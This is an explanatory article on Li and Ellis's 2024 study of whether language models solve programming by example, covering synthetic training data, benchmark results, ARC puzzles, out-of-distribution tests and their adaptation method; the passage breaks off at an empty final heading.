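# "Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?", the 2024 paper by Wen-Ding Li and Kevin Ellis

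## Inferring a program from examples, and why language models were a new way to do it

Programming by example (PBE) means inferring a computer program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs, with no description in words of what the program should do. A spreadsheet user with a column of names types "Yahav, E." next to "Dr. Eran Yahav", perhaps fills in one or two more, and the system finds a program that completes the rest. PBE is part of program synthesis, the field of computer science concerned with generating programs from specifications. Gulwani and Jain (2019), in *Programming by Examples*, attribute its appeal partly to who can use it. They say that 99% of computer users cannot program and would struggle to write a logical specification, but can usually give an example.

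In *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?* (2024), Wen-Ding Li and Kevin Ellis of Cornell University asked how far large language models had solved the problem of inferring programs from examples. They presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Large language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, including source code, and by 2024 they were already good at writing programs from written instructions.

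Their formal statement of the task is short. Let X₁, X₂, … be the given inputs, Y₁, Y₂, … the matching outputs, and ℒ the programming language in use. The system must

choose a program ρ in ℒ with ρ(Xᵢ) = Yᵢ for every given example i,

and it succeeds if

ρ(X′ⱼ) = Y′ⱼ for every held-out example j.

Held-out examples are pairs that the tester hides from the system. The system can check its program against the given examples but not the hidden ones, and this is much of what makes PBE hard. (The paper's displayed equations mistakenly have ρ(Yᵢ) on the right-hand side, but the sentence introducing them states the condition correctly.)

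### Why a few examples never settle the program

One of Li and Ellis's own problems shows the difficulty. The system receives three pairs of number lists, which appear here beside the results of two simple rules:

| Input | Output | Subtract the smallest item | Subtract the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 8 | 2, 0, 6 | 2, 0, 6 | 2, 0, 6 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
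| -7, 0, 2 | 0, 7, 9 | 0, 7, 9 | -7, 0, 2 |

The first two pairs fit both rules. Only the third distinguishes between them, because there the second item is no longer the smallest.

Even so, three pairs do not determine the program. "Subtract the smallest item, but return any list of more than four items unchanged" fits all of them. So does a program that stores the three outputs and answers every other input with an empty list. Similar alternatives can be written for any number of pairs, so, as *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) puts it, any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many programs. A PBE system therefore needs some preference, called an inductive bias, among programs that fit the examples equally well.

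The ambiguity arises in ordinary office work. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) recounts an exchange on an Excel help forum in which a user wanted to extract a number such as 865-000-0000 from longer lines of text. From the first examples, an expert inferred "take the twelve characters after the closing bracket", which failed on a line without a bracket. The expert then proposed finding the first hyphen and taking three characters to its left and eight to its right, which failed on a line containing the name GEDA-MARY. The third attempt looked for any characters in the pattern ???-???-???? and satisfied the user. A stricter version that accepted only digits would have worked equally well on that spreadsheet, so the expert did not need to choose between them. A PBE system likewise needs only to find a program that agrees with the intended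 one on the inputs that will come up.

The preference matters more when there are fewer examples. Gulwani and Jain compared ways of choosing a program on 640 tasks from real customer use. With one example, choosing at random gave the correct program 22% of the time, choosing the shortest program 37%, and using a ranking function trained on other tasks 65%. A second example raised these figures to 60%, 69% and 81%.

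### Short programs and small languages

The simplest PBE systems enumerate programs from shortest to longest, run each on the given inputs, and stop when one produces the given outputs. This favors short programs, which is sensible because a program that merely stores its examples tends to be long.

Search is difficult because the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with length. If ten functions are plausible at each step, there are 100,000 programs of five calls and 10³² of thirty-two. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) found that sorting a list of numbers took 32 function calls when written in their system's initial basic operations. They estimated that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find that program.

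Designers of practical systems handled this by restricting the language. A domain-specific language is a programming language built for one kind of task, with few operations and tight rules on how they combine. The best-known example is the language behind Flash Fill (FlashFill in research papers), which Microsoft has shipped in Excel since 2013. Gulwani designed the language after studying what people asked for on help forums. A program in it builds its output by joining pieces, each of which is either fixed text or a stretch of the input between two positions. To get "15Z" from "BTR KRNL WK CORN 15Z", for instance, the program copies everything from the first number to the end of the line. The language also has conditions and a limited kind of loop. Gulwani left out the more general text patterns that programmers use because including them would have prevented the system from listing the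 matching patterns efficiently.

These restrictions let the algorithm search many programs at once instead of trying them one at a time. Suppose the output is the phone number 425-706-7709, which is twelve characters long. There are 2,048 ways to cut it into consecutive pieces, but they all draw on the same 78 pieces. For each piece, the algorithm finds every way to produce it from the input. It stores the results in a graph where each path from the start of the output to its end is a program. It builds one graph per example and intersects the graphs, which leaves the programs that fit all of those examples. If the formats differ too much for this to work, it sorts the examples into groups that can each be handled this way and finds a condition that tells the groups apart. It then ranks simpler programs higher. The whole procedure took less than a tenth of a second on average across more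 than 100 test problems.

The drawback is that the system can find only programs that its language can express. Gulwani's system could not convert dates to days of the week or do arithmetic. To sum the numbers in "Alpha 10 Beta 20 Charlie 30 Delta", it could produce the text "10+20+30", which Excel then had to evaluate.

A restricted language can also hide what went wrong. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted the page hits for every web link in a folder named "pictures", and the system produced the right column even though its language had no way to refer to that word. Its program checked whether the address contained six slashes, which was true of all the picture links in this spreadsheet and no others, but an extra subfolder in an address would have broken it.

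Ellis had worked on this bottleneck before. He and his colleagues at MIT built DreamCoder, which extends its own domain-specific language by turning pieces of code that recur in its solutions into new functions. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to guide the search. With the functions DreamCoder had learned, a sorting program needed only five function calls, and the search found it in less than ten minutes.

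### Python, with a language model to propose the programs

A general-purpose language such as Python can in theory express any computable function. Li and Ellis illustrate the benefit with two small tasks. In the first, the program must number the lines of a short verse by putting "1:", "2:" and so on in front of them. This requires counting the lines and writing the count into the text, a mixture of numbers and strings that the domain-specific languages for text editing do not allow. In the second, the examples pair NY with New York and CA with California. The generated program contains a table of states that includes Alabama and Alaska, which the examples do not mention. The name that goes with AL cannot be inferred from two pairs, so it came from the model's training data.

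For an enumerating system, though, a richer language only makes the haystack bigger. Something has to take over the job that the small language did, which was to make promising programs easy to reach. A language model trained on source code can do this, because it defines a probability distribution over programs: given a prompt, it produces sensible Python often and strange Python rarely. It need not get the program right at once, either, since the examples are there to test each proposal. The procedure, sample and check, runs as follows:

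1. The examples go into a prompt. For number lists, Li and Ellis's prompt asks for a function that satisfies a series of assertions, each stating that a certain input must give a certain output.
2. The model generates K programs from this same prompt. K is the search budget.
3. An ordinary Python interpreter runs every program on the given inputs, and the system discards each one that contradicts an example.
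4. The system picks one of the surviving programs at random. If there are none, it has failed.

The tester then runs the chosen program on the held-out examples. Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a program that fits the given examples. If each sample independently has a chance p of fitting them, the chance that at least one of K samples fits is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is 87% when p is 1% and K is 200. A model that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can therefore still be a useful PBE system if running programs takes little compute.

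The check cannot remove the ambiguity. If the system had seen only the first two list pairs above, "subtract the second item" would have passed, and a random pick among the passing programs might have selected it. The system relies on the model to propose the natural rule more often than other rules that happen to fit the examples.

Much of this machinery was familiar by 2024 from systems that write code from a description in words, which may also sample many programs and filter them with test cases. A description such as "subtract the smallest number from every number in the list" specifies what the program must do on every list, so the model's work is close to translation. With three pairs of lists as examples, the program's behaviour is specified only for those three inputs, and the model has to generalise to the rest. Li and Ellis therefore describe PBE as few-shot inductive inference,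 which means inferring a general rule from a handful of cases. They point out that PBE extends well beyond spreadsheets. Continuing a number sequence is PBE with positions as inputs, and compressing data is PBE with no input and the data as the output.

### Three kinds of problem, and two possible answers

Li and Ellis chose three domains. One is list problems, in which a program turns one list of whole numbers into another. Many of these come from a benchmark of 100 functions that Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, including Ellis, built to study how people learn rules, described in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (2024). The functions vary widely in difficulty. Nearly everyone who saw 1, 3, 9, 7 become 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7 found the rule within three examples. Another function returns the third, second and first items, then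 the number 4, then the fifth and seventh items, and about half of the participants never found it. Li and Ellis took further list problems from a collection that Kensen Shi and colleagues published in 2023, which contains less common operations.

Text editing is the kind of task Flash Fill was built for. In one problem, 18:25:57 becomes "6PM to 8PM" and 07:00:20 becomes "6AM to 8AM", so the program has to read the time, round the hour down to an even number and write a two-hour range. The problems come from two sets, SyGuS and Microsoft's PROSE, which is considerably harder.

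The programs for the drawing problems are in the style of LOGO, a language whose commands move a pen across a canvas. For example, moving forward 4 units and then turning left 45 degrees, repeated eight times, draws an octagon. The system sees a picture and must produce a program that draws it. This is PBE with one example and an empty input, so the only difficulty is finding a program that fits, since there are no new inputs on which it could go wrong. Li and Ellis trained language models that read only text, so they divided each picture into a 32 by 32 grid and replaced each cell with a digit from 0 to 9 for the amount of black in it. They included drawing because this kind of code is probably scarce in language models' training data, whereas list and text functions resemble programs that are common there.

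Li and Ellis also explain what each answer to their question would mean. If language models could do PBE, it would no longer depend on special languages, and people could use it with the full range of Python. If the models could not, that would point to "a deficit of inductive reasoning and problem solving", and would suggest that they rely too heavily on natural-language cues when they write code. Failure by a model that has only been prompted might not show such a deficit, since the model may lack practice with the format. Li and Ellis tested models both as released and after further training on PBE problems.

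## Fine-tuned models on problems like their training data

Training a language model for PBE requires many programs, each paired with sample inputs and the outputs it produces. The web has plenty of source code but no comparably large collection of short, runnable programs with representative examples. Such data is even scarcer for unusual programs, such as those that make drawings. Li and Ellis therefore had a language model write most of the training data, starting from a small number of solved problems.

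### From a few dozen problems to thousands

These solved problems are the seed set. For lists it held 50 problems, for text editing 40 from the PROSE collection, and for drawings 200. The model that multiplied them was DeepSeekCoder, an open model trained on source code, in its version with 33 billion parameters (33B). The procedure had three steps:

1. A prompt shows the model several seeds and asks for more problems of the same kind. The list prompt casts it as a computer science professor who sets puzzles for a student. The text prompt tells it that Excel has just gained a Python feature, and asks for a two-column table together with a function that turns the first column into the second.
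2. A Python interpreter runs each new program on the new inputs, and the results become the outputs.
3. A filter discards unusable material. For lists, this included programs too similar to ones already in the set.

The model writes its own outputs in the first step because the prompts ask for complete test cases. Li and Ellis corrected these outputs by running the code, which makes the procedure tolerant of programming mistakes. Suppose the code is meant to remove duplicates from a list but removes the last item instead. The code and its true outputs still make a valid training problem, though not the intended one. If Li and Ellis had kept the model's outputs, the same mistake would have left the program paired with examples it does not fit.

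This yielded 10,000 synthetic problems each for lists and text, and 32,000 for drawings. Li and Ellis then fine-tuned two sizes of DeepSeekCoder, 7B and 33B, separately for each domain. They used LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains smaller matrices added to them.

### Running the interpreter backwards

An interpreter takes a program ρ and inputs X and returns outputs Y. The fine-tuned model receives X and Y and has to produce ρ. Its training adjusts the weights θ to

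maximise log q_θ(ρ | X, Y), where (ρ, X) ~ 𝒢 and Y = ρ(X).

Here q_θ(ρ | X, Y) is the probability that the model assigns to program ρ after seeing the examples, and 𝒢 is the distribution of programs and inputs that the generator produces when prompted with seeds. Each training problem is made by running a program on its inputs to get the outputs, and the model learns to recover the program from both. Li and Ellis describe this as teaching the network to invert the execution of Python.

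Ideally, such training would produce a model that follows Bayes' rule. 𝒢 acts as the prior, which is how likely each program is before any examples are seen. The interpreter provides the likelihood, which for a deterministic program is 1 if the program turns X into Y and 0 if it does not. A perfect model would therefore assign zero probability to every program that contradicts the examples and divide the probability among the rest in proportion to the prior.

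The earlier list example had two rules, "subtract the smallest item" and "subtract the second item". If the generator writes the first rule nine times as often as the second, and no other program it writes fits, then a perfect model given only the two ambiguous pairs would propose the first rule 90% of the time and the second 10%. Given the third pair too, it would always propose the first. The inductive bias that PBE needs thus comes from the seeds and from the kinds of programs the generator tends to write when imitating them.

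Most of the programs the fine-tuned models generated failed the check against the given examples, so the system still sampled programs and checked them after fine-tuning.

### The scores

Li and Ellis tested the models on problems that came from the same collections as the seeds but were not among them.

| | Lists | Text editing | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed problems | 50 | 40 | 200 |
| Synthetic training problems | 10,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 |
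| Test problems | 77 | 100 | 111 |
| Examples shown per problem | 10 | 10, where available | 1 picture |
| Held-out examples per problem | 54 | at least 1 | none |

On list problems, the fine-tuned model solved more than GPT-4 did from a prompt, and more than the best symbolic search methods in a study by Rule and colleagues, which compared systems including Metagol and Fleet. Each problem had 54 held-out examples, so a wrong program was unlikely to pass by luck. The model also beat LambdaBeam, a search system guided by a neural network, on LambdaBeam's own benchmark, even though the seeds for the model's training data came from elsewhere.

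Both sizes of model also solved all ten list problems from the benchmark of λ², a well-known symbolic synthesiser. This result deserves less weight because the problems are tasks such as reversing a list or dropping its last element, and Li and Ellis say that many of them are plausibly in the pretraining data. A model trained on hundreds of examples of such a function may only need to recognise it.

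This explanation is less plausible for the drawings, since programs for them are rare online. The model received each drawing only as a grid of digits and found correct programs for 90% of the 111 test drawings. That was a higher share than DreamCoder, which introduced the first version of these problems, or LILO and ReGAL, which also receive a written description of how to draw the picture.

Li and Ellis had worked on several of the systems that their models beat, and they knew the benchmarks well. Ellis co-wrote DreamCoder and the study by Rule and colleagues, and both he and Li worked on LambdaBeam.

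### Text editing, and what "at least as effective" leaves out

For text editing, Li and Ellis report two measures. Generalisation accuracy is the share of problems on which the system's chosen program gives the right output for every held-out example. Oracle accuracy is the share on which the system generated any correct program, which is the score it would get if an oracle always picked the right program from those that passed the given examples.

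| System | Generalisation accuracy | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FlashFill | 33% | not reported |
| FlashFill++ | not reported | about 100% |
| Fine-tuned 33B model | 82% | 88% |

On 12% of the problems, the fine-tuned model never produced a correct program within its budget. On another 6% it did, but the random choice among passing programs landed on a wrong one. More samples might help with the first kind of failure, while the second calls for a better way of choosing or another example from the user. The 7B model reached a generalisation accuracy of 76%, six points below the larger model, which has more than four times as many parameters.

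The 82% may be somewhat too high. The PROSE files contain no separate test data, so Li and Ellis held back some of each problem's own examples for testing, sometimes only one when a problem had few. A program can get one held-out example right and still fail on other inputs.

FlashFill's 33% comes from Excel for Mac, where the researchers opened each problem as a spreadsheet and pressed the keys that trigger the feature. The fine-tuned model beats it by a wide margin, but FlashFill is the older product. Its successor from Microsoft's researchers, FlashFill++, also searches a domain-specific language. Oracle accuracy is the only measure available for both FlashFill++ and the fine-tuned model, and FlashFill++ scores about 100% to the fine-tuned model's 88%.

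This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where Li and Ellis write that "in every case" their final model is at least as effective as custom symbolic search over domain-specific languages. They are more careful in the results section, where they write that the model approaches the level of FlashFill++. The comparison is also incomplete, because a high oracle accuracy does not show how often FlashFill++ would pick the right program from those it finds, so it could in principle generalise less well than the model. But nothing in the table supports "in every case", and text editing is the main commercial use of PBE.

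### What a solution costs

The fine-tuned model almost never wrote a correct program on its first attempt. Li and Ellis report that it needed tens or hundreds of samples, which took roughly a few minutes per problem on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation graphics card. Gulwani's original spreadsheet algorithm took less than a tenth of a second on average. Someone tidying one column on a laptop is unlikely to have such a card or to wait that long, and Li and Ellis say practical use may require much smaller networks.

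This is still a very efficient search, because even a few thousand programs are a tiny fraction of the Python programs of useful length. The model must somehow be concentrating its guesses.

### What makes a problem easy for the model

It is fairly clear which problems are easy for older systems. Enumeration succeeds when the program is short, and FlashFill's method succeeds when FlashFill's language can express the program. Li and Ellis looked for a similar rule for the fine-tuned models by comparing the average number of samples each problem needed with three properties of its solution.

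The comparison relies on the fact that a model that writes a certain program with probability p needs 1/p samples on average to produce it. Researchers often express p as a description length, −log₂ p, measured in bits. A program with probability 1 in 1,024 has a description length of 10 bits and takes about 1,000 samples. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of samples, so a 20-bit program takes about a million.

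One candidate predictor was program size, on the theory that longer programs are harder. Another was description length under the prior, which is low for the sort of program the generator often writes. This would be the best predictor if fine-tuning had only taught the model what programs in its domain tend to look like, and it then guessed without using the examples. The third was description length under the fine-tuned model given the examples, −log q_θ(ρ | X, Y).

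This last quantity predicted the number of samples best. Program size and description length under the prior both predicted it poorly.

The result is evidence against blind guessing, because a blind guesser samples from the prior, so the number of draws it needs depends only on the program's probability under that prior. A program with a description length of 30 bits under the prior would take a blind guesser about a billion draws to find. If the fine-tuned model finds it in about 250 draws, the program's description length has fallen to about 8 bits, and the examples have supplied the other 22.

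The more informative finding is that neither a program's length nor its familiarity accounts for difficulty. Probability under q_θ is the best predictor, but this is less informative because the system draws its samples from q_θ, so a program that q_θ makes likely will almost inevitably turn up early. The match is imperfect partly because many different programs can solve the same problem, and the probability of one doesn't capture the combined probability of all of them.

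Nobody knows why the model assigns the right program a high probability for one set of examples and a low probability for another. Li and Ellis acknowledge that their analysis "just pushes the question back one stage further". People therefore cannot tell from looking at a new problem whether the model will solve it, though they often can with a small programming language whose limits are written down.

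Li and Ellis also suggest a possible reason why the approach works. Language models tend to produce many different plausible continuations, including false ones, which is a fault in most uses. In PBE, a wrong program wastes only one run of the interpreter, but the problem goes unsolved if the model never proposes a right one. A model that proposes varied programs is therefore better than one that keeps repeating its most likely answer. This argument holds only to the extent that the check can tell right programs from wrong ones, and the six-point gap between oracle and generalisation accuracy comes from cases in which it could not.

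### The same idea on ARC puzzles

The list, text and drawing benchmarks each contain one kind of problem. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is far more varied. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules involve ideas such as symmetry, counting, gravity and objects that hide one another.

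Li, Hu, Ellis and colleagues (2024) adapted the recipe to these puzzles in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They began with 100 hand-written seeds and later added 60. A language model cannot reliably write a precise grid in which, say, three shapes must not touch, so each seed contained a second program that generates suitable input grids at random. The language model that generated new puzzles then wrote both programs for each one. The largest training set contained 400,000 problems.

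The team trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One wrote Python programs, which the system could check against the examples. The other predicted the output grid directly, an approach called transduction. On 400 public validation puzzles, with two attempts at each, the program-writing model solved 38% and the direct predictor 43%. The combined system used a program if any fitted the examples and direct prediction otherwise. It solved 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2% but far below the best person's 97.8%.

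The large gain from combining the two models shows that they were solving different puzzles, although both had started from the same network. Programs did better at counting and chaining several operations, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical. This is a limit of PBE, since some patterns that a network can learn from examples are awkward to write as code. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's ARC competition, likewise found that all the top entries combined the two methods, and that the best entries using only one scored around 40%.

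As before, some programs fitted the examples but gave a wrong answer on the test grid. This happened with about 9% of the fitting programs. Li and colleagues found that in about half of the affected puzzles, most of the fitting programs still agreed on the right answer, so a majority vote would do better than a random pick. The search also took a lot of computing again, with 20,000 programs sampled per puzzle to reach 38%. With only a few hundred samples, to meet the competition's computing limits, the program writer solved 14% of the public puzzles and 4% of the private ones, and the combined system solved 19% of the private ones.

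More synthetic data improved the results, but more hand-written seeds soon stopped helping. Li and colleagues suspect that a hundred or so seeds already cover most of the concepts that matter. They count the seeds, not the 400,000 variations, as the system's true training data, and by that count it learned a great deal from very little data. They concede, however, that solving new puzzles does not make the system better at learning from examples. Its knowledge of ARC came from people who had solved ARC puzzles and written down how they did it.

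ARC scores have since risen far beyond these. In November 2026, the *Results* table kept by ARC Prize, the competition's organiser, listed GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 at 98.5% on the original benchmark and between 91% and 96% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. These are general-purpose models, and the test scores only the output grid, so the figures do not show whether a model inferred an explicit program. Systems small enough to run offline within the competition's limits have also caught up, with their best score on ARC-AGI-2 rising from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

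## Fine-tuned models on problems unlike their training data

A system that enumerates programs from shortest to longest has no training data for a new problem to differ from. Some symbolic systems always find a program that fits the examples if their language contains one. A fine-tuned model finds programs quickly because it was trained on similar problems, and it may lose this advantage on problems unlike those. Li and Ellis measured the loss by choosing seed problems that differed from the test problems in a known way.

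### Three mismatches between training and test

For text editing, the seeds came from SyGuS and the test problems from the harder and noisier PROSE set.

For lists, the seeds came from the benchmark of Rule and colleagues, and the test problems came from the benchmark that Shi, Dai and colleagues built to test their search system in *LambdaBeam* (2023). Many of the test problems involve operations that take another function as input. One is Scan, which goes through a list and uses the function to combine each item with the result so far. *DeepCoder* (2016), which describes the language that Shi and colleagues extended, gives the running maximum as an example. With "take the larger" as the function, Scan turns 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 into 3, 3, 4, 4, 5. With addition, it gives the running total 3, 4, 8, 9, 14.

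Li and Ellis split the drawing problems by program length. They kept the 156 of the original 200 seeds whose programs had at most 12 lines, and tested on the 31 test-set drawings with longer programs. They used the 7B model for all three experiments because it takes less compute.

Performance fell in all three domains. In text editing, the model trained from PROSE seeds solved 76% of the PROSE test problems, and the model trained from SyGuS seeds solved 59%, still well above FlashFill's 33%. The list model also kept its lead over LambdaBeam.

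Both text scores are for PROSE problems, so the difficulty of the test alone cannot explain the 17-point gap. But the training sets differ in both difficulty and kind, since SyGuS problems are easier than PROSE problems. A model trained on equally hard problems of another kind might have lost less. The drawing experiment has the same ambiguity, because long programs are both unfamiliar to the model and more complicated.

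### Sketches drawn by hand

Li and Ellis also built an interface for drawing pictures by hand, and gave the sketches to a model trained only on clean computer graphics. On their project page, they call these problems "very out-of-distribution". In their demonstration, the model generated 64 programs for each sketch. Most did not fit, but some were reasonable. Li and Ellis give no score for the sketches, so it is unclear how often the model succeeds on them.

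Wen, Staub and Singla (2026) later measured this kind of transfer in *TurtleAI*. They took 102 drawing exercises from a platform that teaches programming to children and copied each one by hand. They fine-tuned several models on 738,126 synthetic examples generated from ten seeds, all with clean pictures. Unlike Li and Ellis's models, these received the image itself and had one attempt per drawing.

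| Model | Clean, before training | Clean, after | Hand-drawn, before | Hand-drawn, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 11.8% | 35.3% | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Pixtral, 12B | 9.8% | 27.5% | 2.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 1.0% | 28.4% | 0% | 6.9% |

After this training, each model solved between 18 and 28 more drawings when given clean pictures. On the sketches, the two small models each solved seven more and the large one solved one fewer. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 28.4% of the sketches without this training, so at least some of them were clear enough to solve.

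Li and Ellis also sorted the large model's failures on the clean pictures by cause. Fine-tuning cut programming errors from 30.4% of the drawings to 6.9%, but errors in perceiving the picture or its layout hardly changed. Fine-tuning therefore mainly improved the model's coding, which helps little when the difficulty is interpreting wobbly lines.

### Adaptation

Li and Ellis proposed a remedy for unfamiliar problems, which they call adaptation. They have in mind a user whose problems differ from the training data. This user supplies examples but no programs, and can tell the system whether a program it found behaves correctly. The procedure runs in rounds:

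1. Generate synthetic problems from the current seed set and fine-tune the model on them.
2. Let the model attempt the new problems, with up to K programs for each.
3. Keep the programs that pass the check.
4. Add these programs, with their inputs and outputs, to the seed set and start again.

If Sᵢ is the seed set in round i, A is the collection of new problems and q_θᵢ is the model trained in that round, then

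Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ ∪ {(ρ, X, Y) : (X, Y) ∈ A, ρ ~ q_θᵢ(· | X, Y), ρ(X) = Y}.

Each solved problem becomes a seed, and the generator produces many variations on it for the training data. If the model solves one drawing with a long program, the next round of training can include many similar drawings. This makes the model more likely to write long programs, which may let it solve drawings it could not solve before.

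Li and Ellis describe the procedure as a form of the wake-sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 1995. Wake-sleep trains a generative model, which produces data from hidden causes, together with a recognition model, which infers the causes from the data. In the sleep phase, the generative model produces imaginary data with known causes, and the recognition model learns to recover them. In the wake phase, the recognition model infers the causes of real data, and the generative model learns from those inferences.

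In PBE, the program is the hidden cause and its outputs are the data. The generator prompted with seeds is the generative model, and the fine-tuned model is the recognition model. Ordinary fine-tuning has only the sleep phase, and adaptation adds the wake phase. Adaptation changes the generator only by giving it new seeds to imitate, without updating its weights.

### What adaptation gained

Adaptation raised the share of problems solved by around 10 percentage points or more in every domain. Relative to the starting score, the gain was about 16% for text and lists and about 190% for drawings. In text editing, a 16% rise takes the score from 59% to roughly 68%, which recovers about half of what the model had lost.

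The 190% gain for drawings comes from only 31 problems. A ten-point gain on that test is about three more drawings, which would take the model from one or two solved drawings to four or five. Tripling the number solved is encouraging, but a few different drawings in the test set could have changed the percentage a lot.

The text experiment had more problems but gave the system extra help. Because some PROSE problems have very few examples, Li and Ellis used all the test cases to decide which of the 100 problems the SyGuS-trained model had solved. It had solved 64, and its programs for those became seeds. This is like having a user confirm that each program works. With only the given examples, the system would also have added some programs that fit those examples but fail on other inputs, and would then have trained on variations of those incorrect programs.

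The appendix doesn't mention any further PROSE problems set aside for the final test, so some of the gain may come from problems the model had already solved once, with a lucky sample, and could solve more reliably after training on variations of its own solution. Such a gain is useful to someone who regularly meets the same sort of problem, but it is weaker evidence that the model can handle new ones.

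### Does drawing enough samples guarantee progress?

Each round of adaptation has to solve at least one new problem, or the next round has nothing new to learn from. Li and Ellis write that in theory this is "guaranteed given enough inference-time compute", meaning a large enough number of samples, K. The argument is that a model sampling from its full distribution gives every program some probability above zero, so the chance of never sampling a given program approaches zero as K grows.

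This is correct, but it would be equally correct for a machine that typed characters at random. What matters in practice is how large p is compared with the number of programs anyone can afford to draw:

| Probability that one draw solves the problem | Chance of a solution in 2,000 draws | Draws needed for an 86% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2,000,000 |

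Drawing two million programs at a hundred a minute would take about two weeks for a single problem, and p could be even smaller.

The long drawings are a practical case. Li and Ellis found that before adaptation, the model could solve only a handful of them, and only with a large search budget. After adaptation, it quickly solved drawings similar to those few but never produced a correct program for drawings unlike them. A model trained on long programs from the start could solve these drawings, so neither the network nor the grid of digits was the obstacle. The model trained on short programs gave the correct programs too little probability, and the solutions it did find were too different from those programs to help it adapt.

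Li and Ellis suggest drawing more samples or adding "steppingstone" problems of intermediate difficulty, which would take less compute. They did not test this, but Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested a similar idea with reinforcement learning in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* Like adaptation, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led the model to a correct answer. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given endpoint. With ten branches of ten nodes each, a 1.5B model never found the path, so it had no success to learn from. Four training methods failed, including three designed for situations where success is rare.

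The model did learn the task when half the training problems were smaller stars, with five branches of five nodes. Much easier stars, with only two branches, did not help. After training on those, the model often explored two branches and then committed to an answer, which does not work when there are ten. Mixing every available level of difficulty also worked, so nobody had to identify the right intermediate problems in advance. If the same holds for drawings, a collection with programs of 13, 15 and 20 lines would work better for adaptation than one that skips straight to the longest programs.

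Training may also work without intermediate problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a 4B model solve puzzles by writing programs in a notation they had invented, which the model could not have seen before. On one family of puzzles, it produced no fully correct program in 128 attempts per puzzle. Sun and colleagues first rewarded it for the fraction of test cases that each program passed, and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 further training steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the trained model solved all 100 held-out puzzles in the family.

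Li and Ellis's adaptation discards a program that gets nine out of ten examples right, just as it discards one that gets none right. Partial credit would make use of that difference, but it would be harder to give for drawings, which have only one example each and would need a measure of how closely two pictures match. Sun and colleagues also found that their training carried over well to harder versions of a problem and to combinations of known skills, but poorly to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

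### New behaviour and new structure

It is uncertain how unfamiliar the test problems were in all of Li and Ellis's experiments, because DeepSeekCoder had been trained on a great deal of code before fine-tuning, and that code may well have included running maximums. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *Beyond the Training Distribution* by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, from scratch on programs from a set they had listed in full.

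Voigt and colleagues enumerated about 7 million programs, each an arithmetic expression in one variable, such as sin(x) − x, with at most six operations. For each problem, the model receives 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write an expression that reproduces all of them. The models had two to eight layers, and each trained on up to a million programs.

Voigt and colleagues measured how far apart two programs are by comparing their behaviour (the shape of the curve that a program's outputs trace) and, separately, their structure (how the operations nest inside one another). Two programs can be similar on one measure and different on the other. For example, x × (x + x) and x × x + x × x always give the same result but have different structures, while sin(x) − x and sin(x) × x have similar structures but very different curves.

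For each measure, Li and Ellis trained a model on programs from the central 80% of the range, then tested it on other programs from that region and on programs outside it.

| What was new in the outer region | Solved inside the region, one attempt | Solved outside it, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |

The model did no worse on problems that required new behaviour, provided it could produce that behaviour with familiar kinds of expression. When problems required new structure, it solved about 30% fewer. With ten attempts per problem, the scores for structure rose to 41.6% inside the region and 30.5% outside, so more attempts improved both scores but left most of the relative gap. Larger models did better overall, but the gap remained.

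The main data set often contains several expressions for the same behaviour, so a test problem could have the same behaviour as a training example. Voigt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only the shortest expression for each behaviour. The loss from new structure grew to more than 55%, and new behaviour again caused no loss. But these models solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either region at the first attempt, so the percentages are based on very small numbers.

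Voigt and colleagues trained models on samples chosen in different ways from the same 7 million programs, then tested each model on the others' samples. On unfamiliar samples, the problems a model solved were closer to its training data, on average, than those it failed. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models fill in gaps between programs from their training data rather than build solutions from first principles. This fits the results on long drawings, where adaptation helped only with problems similar to those the model could already solve. However, the finding is a correlation, and programs far from the training data may also be harder for other reasons.

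Models also generalised better from some samples than from others. A model trained on programs chosen for varied behaviour solved 30.5% of the problems from its own sample but only about 10% from the others. One trained on a sample varied in both behaviour and structure solved about 19% of the problems from each sample. A narrow seed set may involve the same tradeoff, with a higher score on familiar problems and a larger drop on unfamiliar ones.

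These results do not carry over directly to large language models. The networks were tiny, had no pretraining on other code, and wrote each expression without step-by-step reasoning. They also failed most problems even when the problems resembled their training data. A structure that is new to such a network may be common in the millions of Python files used to train a large language model. Still, the study cleanly separates two kinds of novelty and gives a reason to suspect that problems that need an unfamiliar arrangement of code are the harder kind.

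### Why Li and Ellis did not call PBE solved

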